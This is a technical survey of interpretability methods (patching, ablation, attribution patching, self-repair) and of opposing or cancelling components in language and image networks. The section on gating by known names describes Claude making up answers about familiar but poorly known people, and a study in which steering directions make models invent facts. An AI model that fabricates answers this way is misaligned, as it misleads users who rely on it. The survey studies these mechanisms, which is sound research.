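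Ranking components by the size of their effects, whatever the sign, can still miss most of one side of the opposition. Wang listed the 20 heads with the largest effects in each of three models and checked how many he had already identified as supporting or opposing the correct answer. For one family of tasks, the lists included 9 of the 14 opposing heads but only 1 of the 27 supporting ones. For the other, they included 16 of the 27 supporting heads but only 1 of the 13 opposing ones. It is better to keep the signs and examine the strongest components at both ends of the ranking.

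Averaging over prompts can also hide opposing effects. Kramár and colleagues define a component's importance as the absolute value of its average effect, so positive effects on some prompts cancel negative effects on others. Their fast estimate avoids this by taking absolute values before averaging, but it loses the sign. Reporting both the signed average and the average absolute effect preserves the net direction and the typical size.

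### Patching between prompts that activate a component equally

In the idealised network that Khemais analyses, patching measures the change in a component's contribution between two prompts, while ablation measures its level on one of them. Neither effect limits how large or small the other can be, as three made-up heads illustrate:

| Head | Contribution, studied prompt | Contribution, comparison prompt | Effect of patching | Effect of ablation |
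|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | +2 | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| Q | −2 | −2 | 0 | +2 |
| R | 0 | +3 | +3 | 0 |

Heads P and Q cancel on both prompts. Patching them, separately or together, has no effect, so a search that relies on patching misses them. Ablation reveals both but would miss head R, which patching detects easily.

Ablation or patching alone can therefore give a puzzling result. Ablation can make a component look dispensable, while patching the same component can push the readout past its value on the comparison prompt. Khemais found both results at the same place in a small trained transformer.

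The idealised account is exact only if changing one component leaves the others alone. In a transformer, removing a head also changes the input to the MLP in the same layer. Khemais measured this interaction in 39 ablation experiments on small transformers. The stronger it was, the worse the idealised model predicted the network's behaviour, with a rank correlation of −0.83. (A rank correlation of 1 means that two rankings agree completely, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other.)

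The remedy is to ablate as well as patch, and to include a comparison prompt on which the component is inactive. Wang assigned roles to heads by intervening on pairs of prompts that demonstrated different rules, so a head that contributed −2 under both rules would have scored zero and been excluded. His lists may therefore omit heads that oppose the answer equally under both rules.

### Estimating effects from gradients

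Attribution patching estimates the effect of patching every component at once, from two ordinary runs of the model and one backward pass, the calculation that produces gradients. If δ is the change in a component's activity and ∇R is the gradient of the readout with respect to that activity, the estimate is

estimated effect = ∇R · δ.

This is a first-order estimate, because it assumes that the readout keeps changing at its initial rate. It can fail badly when a component's direct and indirect effects have opposite signs.

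Suppose a component with activity a adds 2a to the readout directly and −2a + a² through a later layer. Patching raises a from 0 to 1. The direct effect is +2 and the indirect effect is −1, so the true total is +1. At a = 0, however, the two routes have gradients of +2 and −2, which sum to zero, so attribution patching gives the component a score of zero.

Kramár and colleagues identified this failure in real models. The more nearly the two effects cancel, the smaller the error that can hide the remainder. Their remedy, GradDrop, repeats the estimate once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and then averages the absolute values. In the example, blocking the later layer leaves the direct effect of +2. In a model with 24 layers, the average is about 0.09, after a small correction for the run that blocks the component's own layer. This is far below the true effect,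 but the component no longer looks inert. That may be enough, since they use the estimates only to decide which components to patch first.

GradDrop was tested on Pythia-12B with a prompt that gives the city Barcelona and asks for its country. Two of the worst misses it corrected were neurons whose direct effects were 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, as we would expect if indirect effects had cancelled most of the direct ones. A third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes. GradDrop helped less when results were averaged over many prompt pairs, because this kind of cancellation tends to depend on the particular pair.

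The full method, AtP\*, also corrects for saturation. An attention weight close to 0 or 1 hardly responds to small changes in its inputs, so its gradient is tiny even if patching would change the weight a lot. AtP\* recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses gradients only for the steps after them.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, instead improve the estimate by adding a second-order term:

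estimated effect = ∇R · δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes. In the example, the second derivative is 2, so the extra term is ½ × 2 × 1² = 1, and the estimate is exactly right. The correction needs only one more backward pass. It can overshoot when δ is large, so they also tried dividing the change into smaller steps and recalculating at each one.

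The error is the average for the five components with the largest true effects, measured as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the names task, a model completes a sentence such as "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to".

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
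| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

The correction nearly eliminates the error in GPT-2 but leaves most of it in Gemma. In Pythia-410M, one step more than doubles the error, and even five steps improve only slightly on the original estimate.

Zhang and Wang also divide the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order estimate to get a warning score. The score is high when first-order effects nearly cancel but the second-order term is substantial, as in the example. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that wrong. In GPT-2, the score flagged a head that ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution patching. The correction moved this head up to 12th.

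Zhang and Wang did not compare their correction with AtP\*, so it's unclear which is better at finding components whose own effects cancel. Both methods also approximate patching, so they share its main limitation. Even a perfect estimate of patching's results would give heads P and Q scores of zero.

### When later components compensate

A problem with ablation is that the rest of the network may respond to it. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 factual prompts. Replacing the output of one attention layer often caused a later attention layer to support the original answer more strongly. Some late MLP layers that had been reducing support for the answer also reduced it less. For ablations in the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost support.

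It is easy to confuse compensation after a removal with opposition before it. McGrath and colleagues describe two simple networks that show the difference. In both, an early part contributes some amount, here +2, and a later part responds to it:

| Network | Early part | Later part, before removal | Output, before | Later part, after removal | Output, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposition | +2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
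| Backup | +2 | 0 | +2 | +2 | +2 |

Removing the early part leaves the output unchanged in both networks, and in both the later part's contribution rises by 2. The networks differ only in how much the later part contributed before the removal. The backup was contributing nothing, so it was not opposing the early part.

Both kinds of response occurred in the real model. After ablations at layer 23 of 32, nearly all of the compensation came from MLP layers reducing their opposition, while attention layers contributed more after ablations at earlier layers. We therefore can't infer the amount of opposition from the amount of compensation.

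Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended this work to single heads and ordinary text, using a million tokens for some models. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes +0.5 to the logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the repair is 0.3. They found that repair was usually incomplete, but it varied widely between tokens and sometimes exceeded the direct effect that was lost.

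Self-repair can hide an opposing head. Suppose a head contributes −2 to the readout, and when we remove it, later components lower the readout by 1.6. The readout then rises by only 0.4 instead of 2, so the head looks much less important than it is.

Normalisation can also create false opposition. Removing a head usually shortens the final vector, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for 30% of self-repair. In Pythia-160M, setting a last-layer head to zero sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token. Judged by ablation alone, the head would have seemed to oppose it. As with direct logit attribution, the final normalisation can't reverse a head's apparent sign if the readout is zero before ablation.

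Experimenters can avoid this problem by scoring the components before removing any. They can then ablate a component twice, first with all later components held at their original values and then with those components allowed to change. The difference between the two results measures how much the network compensates for the ablation.

### Features that are switched off

Anthropic introduced attribution graphs in 2025 to trace how the features active on a prompt influence one another and the answer. Inactive features don't appear in these graphs, even if their inactivity explains the answer. For example, if Claude's default circuit for declining to answer is completely off on the Michael Jordan question, a graph for that prompt omits it. To find the circuit, a researcher needs a prompt that activates it, such as the Michael Batkin question, and can then test what suppresses it.

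Here the graph misses gating rather than cancellation. If the suppression is partial, the weakened feature may still appear, but with a smaller contribution than it would have without the suppression.

### How far do the rankings disagree?

These differences between methods can be large. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) studied two reward models, which give each response a single score that developers can use to train other models. Nadaf ranked each model's 64 attention and MLP layers by the size of their direct contribution to the score, as in direct logit attribution, and again by the size of their patching effect. The average rank correlation between the two rankings was −0.256 in one model and −0.027 in the other.

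On a question about helpfulness, the last three MLP layers of the first model had the largest direct contributions, with the final layer highest at 5.60. Under patching, the first MLP layer had the largest effect, 30.31, and the late layers had almost none. The first layer's high rank makes sense because everything later depends on it.

Nadaf explains the low rank of the late layers by redundancy, with parallel paths making up for the change. Redundancy can't fully explain the low rank of the final MLP layer, because only the normalisation and the scoring step come after it. That layer may also contribute about the same to both responses in the pair, in which case patching it would barely change the score.

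The correlations come from one pair of responses for each of three qualities, so the exact figures may not generalise. But two methods that estimate the effects of patching can also disagree. Li and Subramani compared two such methods across six tasks and five models, and found an average rank correlation of 0.36 between their scores on the same example. The two methods' circuits for a single task overlapped less than the circuits one of them found for different tasks. A component's absence from one method's list is therefore weak evidence that the component does nothing.

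### A search procedure

Together, the remedies suggest the following order of work, much of which follows Wang's design:

1. Define the null. Choose the readout, the baseline and the set of prompts before intervening, and check the readout on individual prompts as well as on average.
2. Score every component on the intact model and keep the signs. Then patch and ablate the strongest candidates on both sides, including any that are equally active on both prompts of a pair.
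3. Assign roles on one set of prompts. Wang used 192 prompts to draw up a shortlist and 200 pairs to sort it. He counted a head only if its effect was statistically significant and averaged at least 5% of the change in the readout between the two prompts.
4. Keep those roles fixed, and ablate each side separately and then both together on new prompts. Wang used 500.
5. Check additivity by comparing the joint effect with the sum of the separate effects.

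Step 4 needs new prompts because, among hundreds of heads, some will have negative scores by chance. A group chosen for its negative scores will therefore seem to oppose the answer on the prompts used to choose it. As another control, Li and Subramani ablate random groups with the same number and types of components, which shows how much of the effect comes from simply damaging the network.

Step 5 has no fixed standard for how closely the separate effects should sum to the joint effect. When Wang set heads to zero, the joint effect was within 0.09 nats of the sum in all six combinations of model and task, but gaps calculated from his figures reach 0.17 nats when he replaced the heads' outputs with averages. In the case closest to complete cancellation, the joint effect was between −0.05 and −0.07 nats in five further samples of prompts, so the balance was less exact than the main test suggested.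 A large gap would suggest gating or compensation, in which case the separate effects would not measure what each side contributed in the intact model.

If the search finds nothing, testing random subsets of components can limit how large an effect it could have missed. Kramár and colleagues use this method to calculate, at a confidence level such as 99%, the largest effect that any component outside the shortlist could have. This makes a negative result much more informative, but the limit applies only to the effect of patching one component at a time. Heads P and Q would fall within any such limit, so ruling them out requires repeating the test with ablation.

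## What cancelling components have been found in neural networks?

Wang's experiments on the Pythia models come closest to the toy example in which two heads cancel. They grew out of work on function vectors, which are sums of attention-head outputs that represent a task. Adding a function vector to a model's activity on another prompt can make the model give antonyms, for instance. Wang found that some of the heads that respond to the examples in a prompt consistently push towards the wrong answer. He calls these heads "cancellers" and those that support the correct answer "writers".

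### Writers and cancellers

The study covered Pythia models with 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters, and two families of rules for labelling pairs of digits. The four hierarchical rules are based on whether the first digit is more than 3, whether the second is more than 3, whether their sum is more than 7, and whether they are equal. The four modular rules are based on whether the sum is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7.

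To assign roles, Wang compared prompts that ended with the same digits but had examples of different rules. He ran the second prompt again with one head's output taken from the first, and let this change reach the logits only by the direct route. The head's score is

d = (R_head − R₂) / (R₁ − R₂),

where R₁ and R₂ are the readouts on the two prompts, measured for the same answer, and R_head is the readout after the change. A score of +0.3 means that the head alone accounts for 30% of the difference between the prompts, and a negative score means that it pushes the other way. The strongest writer averaged +0.51 and the strongest canceller −0.29.

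Wang then set each group's outputs to zero on 500 new prompts. The middle three columns show the change in the average readout, in nats.

| Model and task | Writers, cancellers | Without writers | Without cancellers | Without both | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy without cancellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M, hierarchical | 8, 6 | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 | 54.6% | 61.4% |
| 1B, hierarchical | 9, 4 | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.43 | 57.6% | 60.0% |
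| 1.4B, hierarchical | 10, 4 | −0.32 | +0.15 | −0.13 | 60.8% | 65.4% |
| 410M, modular | 8, 3 | −0.39 | +0.16 | −0.14 | 55.6% | 59.0% |
| 1B, modular | 8, 6 | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 | 54.6% | 58.2% |
| 1.4B, modular | 11, 4 | −0.49 | +0.13 | −0.38 | 56.2% | 59.8% |

The two groups opposed each other in all six cases, but they balanced in only one. In the other five, removing the cancellers had an effect 21% to 47% as large as removing the writers did. So the near-perfect balance in the smallest model may well be a coincidence.

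Removing both groups together always had an effect within 0.09 nats of the sum of the effects of removing each alone. This is evidence that both groups were active and that neither was gating the other. It also suggests that the cancellers weren't simply responding to the writers. If they had been, removing the writers would also have stopped the cancellers from acting, and the separate effects would not have added up to the joint effect.

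The null in the first row is the joint effect of fourteen heads, not the behaviour of the whole model. Removing these heads does not change the model's average preference, which the rest of the network still produces. The two groups of heads cancel only on average. Removing both raised accuracy from 54.6% to 57.6%, which could not have happened if they had cancelled on every prompt.

The balance also depends on how the heads are removed. When Wang replaced the heads' outputs with their averages, removing the writers still lowered the readout in every case, by 0.31 to 0.44 nats, and removing the cancellers still raised it, by 0.09 to 0.29. But in the smallest model on the hierarchical task, the joint effect was now −0.17. Averaging keeps the part of a head's output that is the same on every prompt, whereas zeroing removes it, so this constant part must have contributed to the balance.

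On the hierarchical task, removing the cancellers improved accuracy and removing the writers reduced it, whichever method Wang used. On the modular task, however, replacing the writers with their averages also improved accuracy in all three models, from 54.6% to 63.4% in the 1B model, even though it lowered the average readout. Improved accuracy on that task is therefore weak evidence that the removed heads opposed the correct answer.

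### What the cancellers respond to

Most cancellers use the examples when they oppose the correct answer, rather than always favouring one label, such as B. For 20 of the 27 cancellers (counting a head twice if it is a canceller on both tasks), most of the contribution to the answer came from the digits and labels, although cancellers pay less attention than writers to the example labels and more to the commas and spaces between items.

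Wang tested this on the canceller with the most negative average direct score in each of the six cases. He kept the head's attention weights fixed but shuffled the information that each weight applied to. In the smallest model, where he tested head 4 in layer 11 (L11H4), shuffling changed the score from −0.22 to −0.04 on the hierarchical task and to −0.10 on the modular one. Across the six cases, shuffling removed 52% to 83% of the negative score.

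The same heads can have a different role on another task. The groups kept their roles when Wang tested them on the other family of rules. He also tested the smallest model's groups on prompts that asked for antonyms or capital cities. Removing the cancellers found on the hierarchical task lowered the logit of the correct antonym by 1.56, so these heads strongly supported the correct answer there. On capital cities, removing the cancellers found on either original task raised the correct logit, by 0.14 or 0.23. L11H4 slightly supported the correct antonym and had no clear effect on capitals.

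Some of this change could come from the measure, because Wang used the logit of the correct answer on the word tasks and the difference between two answers on the digit tasks. But a head that opposes the correct label on one task need not oppose correct answers in general. Whether such a head has anything like a drive depends on what it does across many kinds of text. Researchers have studied one head in GPT-2 Small this way.

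### One head in three studies

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) examined how GPT-2 Small, which has twelve layers of twelve attention heads, completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the shop, Mary gave a drink to". Some heads detect the repeated name, "Mary", others stop the "name mover" heads from attending to it, and the name movers then copy the remaining name, "John". Another group, the negative name mover heads, writes in the opposite direction to the name movers and makes the model less confident of "John". This group includes L10H7, which is head 7 in layer 10, counting from zero. The researchers speculated that these heads help the model "hedge", since training penalises confident mistakes heavily.

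McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied L10H7 on ordinary web text of the kind GPT-2 was trained on. They concluded that its main role has nothing to do with names. For the prompt "All's fair in love and", it works as follows:

1. Earlier components predict a word that has already appeared, in this case "love".
2. L10H7 attends to the earlier occurrence of "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which makes other words, such as "war", more probable.

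The head's weights support this account. In a simplified setting where the head attends to a single token, that token is among the ten it suppresses most for 84.7% of the vocabulary. To find out how much of the head's behaviour this explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything it does except copy suppression. They calculated

share explained = 1 − D₁/D₂,

where D₁ is how far the model's output probabilities then moved, and D₂ is how far they moved when the researchers replaced the head's whole direct effect with its average. The result was 76.9%. The account still leaves open exactly when the head becomes active and how strongly.

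It is also unclear why the head exists. Removing its direct effect changed GPT-2 Small from overconfident to underconfident, which fits the hedging explanation. But McDougall and colleagues point out that any hedging could be a side effect, and that the head may have formed to correct earlier heads that copy too readily.

Copy suppression depends on the prediction it opposes. Removing the three main name movers left L10H7 and another negative head, L11H10, with less to suppress, and their weaker opposition accounted for 39% of the self-repair. The negative heads therefore behave more like a reaction to a prediction than an independent opposing force, because they push back only while something is predicting a repeated word.

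The two negative heads also affect each other. L11H10 suppresses a word less when L10H7 has already suppressed it, and more when L10H7 is removed. Removing either head alone therefore understates its contribution. Even together, the two heads didn't suppress the correct name enough to change the model's top answer.

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin et al., 2024) tested GPT-2 Small on false statements such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". In 96% of 10,000 cases, the model gave the false answer (here "Google") a higher probability than the true one ("Apple"). Two attention heads, L10H7 and L11H10, made about 70% of all the contributions that favoured the true answer. They attended to the false answer and lowered its logit rather than promoting the true one.

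| Study | Text | What L10H7 suppresses | Apparent purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Interpretability in the Wild* | Sentences with two names | The correct name | Hedging against mistakes |
| McDougall and colleagues | Ordinary web text | Predicted words that have already appeared | Correcting excessive copying |
| Ortu and colleagues | False statements | The false answer | Supporting facts |

L10H7 suppresses the repeated word in all three rows. This makes the correct answer less likely when it is the repeated word, and more likely when the repeated word is wrong. Someone who saw only the first row could easily conclude that the head works against correct answers in general.

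Ortu and colleagues also showed that the heads' opposition to the false answer had an effect even though the model usually favoured that answer. The model favoured the fact in 4.13% of cases. Removing L10H7 and L11H10 reduced this share to 0.65%, while multiplying their attention to the false answer by five raised it to about 50%. In a larger model, Pythia-6.9B, the same multiplication applied to three heads raised the share from 30% to about 50%.

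### Negative heads in other models

A head is called negative because it lowers the logit of the token it attends to, so it may still help the model answer correctly. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) examines the same kind of sentence in GPT-2 Medium. One negative head attends only to the second mention of the repeated name and lowers that name's logit. This helps because the name is the wrong answer, and the head contributed more than any other to getting the answer right.

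Some attention heads help a model on tasks involving names by steering the name-mover heads away from the repeated name. On questions about the colours of objects, the same heads spread their signal over all the colours, including the correct one. Replacing their activity with activity from another prompt improved the readout by 1–3%, so they were working mildly against the correct answer.

Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, found that the final layer works against correct answers in several models, from GPT-2 Small to the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. When the models recalled facts such as capital cities, attention heads in that layer added support for common words, and the MLP moved the output towards an average of the words in the training text. Lv and colleagues describe this as a universal mechanism against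 overconfidence. That interpretation calls for caution because L10H7 also affected confidence, but researchers later found a more specific description of what it does.

### Forbidden facts

An instruction can also set parts of a model against each other. In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) told the chat version of Llama-2 to complete factual sentences truthfully without using a certain word. For "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of", the forbidden word might be the correct answer, "California", or an incorrect one, such as "Florida". The odds of the model giving the correct answer were, on average, over a thousand times lower when that answer was forbidden than when an incorrect one was.

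"Forbidden Facts: An Investigation of Competing Objectives in Llama-2" divides the final vector of the 7-billion-parameter model into 1,057 components: the original token vector, 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLP layers. In runs that forbade an irrelevant word, it then replaces components, starting with the most important, with their counterparts from runs that forbade the correct answer. Replacing 35 components suppressed the answer as strongly as replacing all 1,057, so the other 1,022 made almost no net difference. Cancellation probably explains part of this, because some heads pushed towards the forbidden answer.

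This method can't fully distinguish cancellation from gating, because a head can lower the odds of "California" either by writing against it or by normally supporting it and contributing less when the prompt forbids it. Many of the most important heads seem to write against the forbidden word. The top ten gave it 20% of their attention on average, compared with less than 1% for the other heads, and their weights tend to lower the logit of whatever token they attend to. But the 35 components varied a lot. The most important head gave the forbidden word 57% of its attention, and another gave it 0.04%.

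Some of the heads also suppressed words that were not forbidden. When the forbidden word was "floor", the model completed the sentence about the bridge with "California" 96.3% of the time. Adding two words to the instructions, so that they described an assistant "from California", lowered the probability to 17.7% and made "San Francisco" the most likely answer. Restoring the top suppressing head's output to what it had been without the two words made "California" the most likely answer again, at 37.3%. The suppression therefore relies on rough cues about which word to suppress, not just the instruction.

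### Negation

A model that performs at about chance may contain mechanisms that favour different answers. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, gave six open models prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and compared the logits of a correct answer, such as "mammal", and an incorrect one, such as "frog". The correct answer had the higher logit on 45% to 58% of the prompts, which is close to chance. Yet adding "not" to a prompt moved the readout towards the correct answer at least 95% of the time.

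The researchers traced many of the errors to attention in the later layers, which promotes words associated with the negated one. They disabled this attention by letting the last position in the prompt attend only to itself and the first token in those layers. Accuracy rose from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral-7B. These figures somewhat overstate the gain because they come from the starting layer that worked best for each model, but all six models improved.

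An accuracy near 50% doesn't show that the two mechanisms balance on any single prompt. The model could strongly favour "frog" on half the prompts and "mammal" on the rest. The accuracy of one model, OLMo-2, on negated prompts fell sharply early in training, then recovered and levelled off, which also points to a bias rather than guesswork.

A model given "not amphibian" could favour "mammal" by suppressing words related to amphibians, or by constructing a representation of the negated phrase that promotes other animals. Zhou and colleagues took the ten words that each middle attention layer promoted most and the ten it suppressed most, and had another language model judge whether they were relevant. They found signs of construction in more than 80% of the examples and of suppression in more than 30%. The difference between the "mammal" and "frog" logits doesn't show which mechanism is responsible,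 because raising "mammal" and lowering "frog" both increase it.

In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" Depending on the model, 37% to 71% of the answers that were correct without the "not" stayed the same when it was added. Even GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 often repeated the original answer. Models repeated an answer more often when they were more confident in it originally.

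The researchers found that even when "not" failed to change Gemma 3-12B's answer, it had an effect inside the model, but one too weak to change the output. One head that helps to retrieve the original answer reads it from words such as "Spain". When the model successfully changed its answer, "not" cut this head's attention to those words from 36.3% to 8.6%. When the model repeated the original answer, "not" cut it only from 38.1% to 17.2%.

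This is partial gating, since "not" weakens the support for "Madrid" at its source. MLP neurons in later layers promote alternatives such as "Paris", which compete with the remaining support for "Madrid". Doubling the effect of "not" on these neurons changed the answer in 41% of the failures. Also removing what the retrieval heads read from words like "Spain" increased this only to 42%. The identified components are therefore only part of the explanation.

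### Cancelling paths in image networks

Opposition can also occur within a single neuron's influence on the output. Liu and colleagues examined a neuron in the first hidden layer of a network that recognises handwritten digits. On images of a 3, the neuron was active but contributed almost nothing to the score for "3". It could affect that score through 16,384 paths, each passing through one of 128 neurons in the second layer and one of 128 in the third. The positive and negative contributions of these paths nearly cancelled for "3", although each was about as large as it was for "8" and "9", where the neuron had a strong net effect.

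These totals changed little across the four baselines Liu and colleagues tried, so the cancellation doesn't depend on a particular choice of baseline. However, they selected the neuron partly because its activity was a poor guide to its contribution, so although it is a clear example of cancellation, we can't infer much from it about how often cancellation happens.

The same network contains both situations from the toy example. Some second-layer neurons passed on almost no net contribution from this neuron because strong paths through them cancelled, as in model 1. Others passed on almost none because all the paths through them were weak, which is closer to model 2.

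In an image transformer, Liu and colleagues studied paths that go through an attention head in each of two chosen layers. Across 50 images of pill bottles, the positive and negative contributions of these paths largely offset each other. Groups of paths grew stronger or weaker from one image to the next, and sometimes changed sign.

Cancellation also occurs in biological vision. Liu and colleagues note that the retina emphasises edges because inhibition cancels excitation wherever the image is uniform. A null response to a blank wall therefore comes from opposing signals, not from their absence. In their model of a mouse retinal cell, the inhibitory paths became active just as the excitatory ones peaked, which suggests that inhibition shapes the timing of the response rather than suppressing it constantly.

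### Gating by known names

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes a circuit that makes Claude decline to answer by default. Features for known names, such as Michael Jordan, switch this circuit off. This can go wrong when a name is familiar but the relevant facts are not. For example, the name of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy may activate enough of these features to switch off the circuit even if Claude doesn't know the answer, and Claude may then make one up.

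*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al., 2024) reports a similar mechanism in other language models. It identifies directions in a model's activity that correspond to entities the model has or lacks information about. Strengthening these directions could make the model refuse to answer questions about known entities, or invent facts about unknown ones when it would otherwise have refused.

These interventions show that recognising a name affects whether the model answers, but not whether recognition switches off the tendency to decline or merely outweighs it. The removal test from the toy example could distinguish the two, because removing a default circuit that is already off would change nothing. In copy suppression, by contrast, L10H7 is active while GPT-2 Small completes the sentence about John and Mary, and removing its direct contribution makes "John" more likely.

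The circuit that completes such sentences contains both kinds of mechanism. The heads that keep the name movers from attending to "Mary" perform gating, because they prevent "Mary" from getting support. The negative heads perform partial cancellation, because they subtract from the support "John" has already received.

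## When is an apparent opposition an artefact of the analysis?

Some opposing components, such as the negative head L10H7 in GPT-2 Small, do affect the answer. But components can also get scores of opposite sign when neither is involved in the choice between two answers, or when the researcher's method creates the opposition.

### Erasure

A component may write a vector to the residual stream that only the next layer or two use. A later component can then free the space by reading the vector and writing its negative. Janiak and colleagues call this erasure, and looked for it in a four-layer language model whose residual stream has 512 dimensions. They measured how much of a head's output b was still present later on with the projection ratio,

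PR = a·b / b·b,

where a is the residual stream at the later point. A ratio of 1 means that all of b is still there, and 0 means that none of it is. If a is instead the output of another component, a negative ratio means that this component writes against b.

On 300 passages from the training data, the output of L0H2, a head in the first layer, stayed almost fully present until layer 2 (counting from zero). The attention heads in layer 2 then reduced the fraction remaining to 0.12. Six of the eight heads wrote outputs that opposed L0H2's, together removing a median of 90.7% of it. When Janiak and colleagues subtracted L0H2's output from what these six heads read, the fraction remaining stayed at 0.91, so the six heads were responding to L0H2's output.

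Six heads erase the output of L0H2, and direct logit attribution makes them look as if they oppose L0H2 over the next word. Across many positions in the text, L0H2's score for the model's top prediction over its second had a correlation of −0.70 with the score of the erasure. The model completed one prompt, "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", with "bottom", and L0H2 got a substantial score in favour of "bottom" over "top". But that score barely changed when the researchers fed L0H2 unrelated text, whereas the same test greatly changed the scores of the four heads that scored highest on the prompt. L0H2's output points towards "bottom" whatever the text is about, and the six heads seem to oppose "bottom" only because they remove that output.

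Ablation can also mislead, because erasure and gating can give the same results. If an eraser cancels all of a writer's +2, removing the writer changes nothing and removing the eraser raises the readout to +2, as with gating in the toy example. The direct scores on the intact model distinguish the two cases, since they are +2 and −2 under erasure but both zero under gating. To tell erasure from real opposition over the answer, we can change the writer's input, as Janiak and colleagues did, or use prompts with different correct answers. A vector that always points towards "bottom" will help on some of these prompts and hurt on others.

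Janiak and colleagues studied one head in one small model and did not show what later components use the freed space for. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a transformer layer can in principle delete a stored vector by writing its negative, making room for another value. In Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda traced erasure to individual neurons in the last MLP layer. The neuron that compensated most for the loss of a head had usually been lowering the correct token's logit, even though the layer as a whole nearly always raised it.

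It is less clear where erasure happens in larger models. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) compared the direction of each layer's output with that of the residual stream in Llama 3.1 70B, using ten maths problems. Apart from a few early layers, the first half of the model tended to write against the stream, while the second half strengthened what was already there. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) compared the input and output weights of MLP neurons in twelve models and found almost the reverse. Neurons in the early-middle layers tended to add more of whatever they detect, and those in later layers tended more towards removing it.

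These results may be compatible, because weights show what a neuron would do when active, whereas Csordás and colleagues measured whole layers, including attention, on actual text. A neuron can remove one direction while its layer strengthens the stream overall. Both results are indirect evidence of erasure, since neither study traced a particular vector from the component that wrote it to the one that removed it.

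### Two neurons that always cancel

An opposition can also be present in the weights and yet have no bearing on what the network does. Take a network with one hidden layer, whose output is

f(x) = Σ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x),

where wⱼ are the input weights of neuron j, aⱼ is its output weight, and σ is a fixed function that turns the neuron's input into its activity. Now add two neurons with the same input weights w, and give them output weights of +k and −k. Together they contribute

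kσ(w·x) − kσ(w·x) = 0

on every input x, for any k. But removing the neuron with weight −k raises the output by kσ(w·x). If the neurons' activity on some input is 3, the output rises by 3 when k is 1 and by 3,000 when k is 1,000.

Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, use the term "zero groups" for sets of neurons whose contributions cancel on every input. According to *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026), if the activation function σ can be any function, added neurons cancel on every input only if the output weights sum to zero within each group that shares the same input weights. Particular functions allow other combinations. For example, two tanh neurons with opposite input weights and equal output weights also cancel, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z).

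No behavioural test could show whether the opposing pair is present or how large k is, because the network behaves the same without the pair as it does with the pair at any value of k. The size of an ablation effect is also a poor guide to a neuron's importance, because it depends on k, which we can choose freely without changing what the network does.

Each neuron in the pair has its own weights and we can remove it, so the pair is more than a change of notation, like rewriting a head's contribution of +1 as +1,001 and −1,000. But the two neurons always have the same activity, so their outputs cancel on every input. We could replace them with one neuron whose output weight is k − k = 0, which is the same as having neither. The opposition would matter only if damage or further training changed one neuron more than the other.

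When a pair cancels only on some inputs, one side prevails on the others, so each side helps to explain how the model's behaviour varies. To test whether a pair cancels on every input, we can remove both sides together on a wide range of inputs and check each input separately, because a pair may balance only on average, as Wang's writers and cancellers did.

Two neurons that nearly cancel may do something useful together. Suppose one computes σ(z + 0.01) with an output weight of 50, and another computes σ(z − 0.01) with an output weight of −50, where σ(z) = log(1 + eᶻ). Together they calculate the slope of σ at z, which neither can do alone. When z is 0, they contribute +34.9 and −34.4, leaving 0.5. Removing either neuron would have an enormous effect, which wrongly suggests two powerful forces in conflict.

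Such pairs arise in training. In *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) trained many small networks from random starting weights. A substantial share ended up with neurons whose input weights were converging while their output weights grew in opposite directions. The researchers expect the same in the MLP layers of transformers but have not yet measured how often it happens there.

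Exact pairs with a large k are probably rarer, because many training methods penalise large weights. Theiss and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the version of a one-hidden-layer network with the smallest weights contains no zero groups, but training may not reach that version.

### Constant contributions

Some components contribute the same amount on every input. The simplest case is a neuron whose input weights are all zero, so its activity depends only on a fixed bias. Two such neurons could add +5 and −5 to the readout on every prompt. Zero ablation would show strong opposition between them, while replacing each neuron's activity with its average would change nothing.

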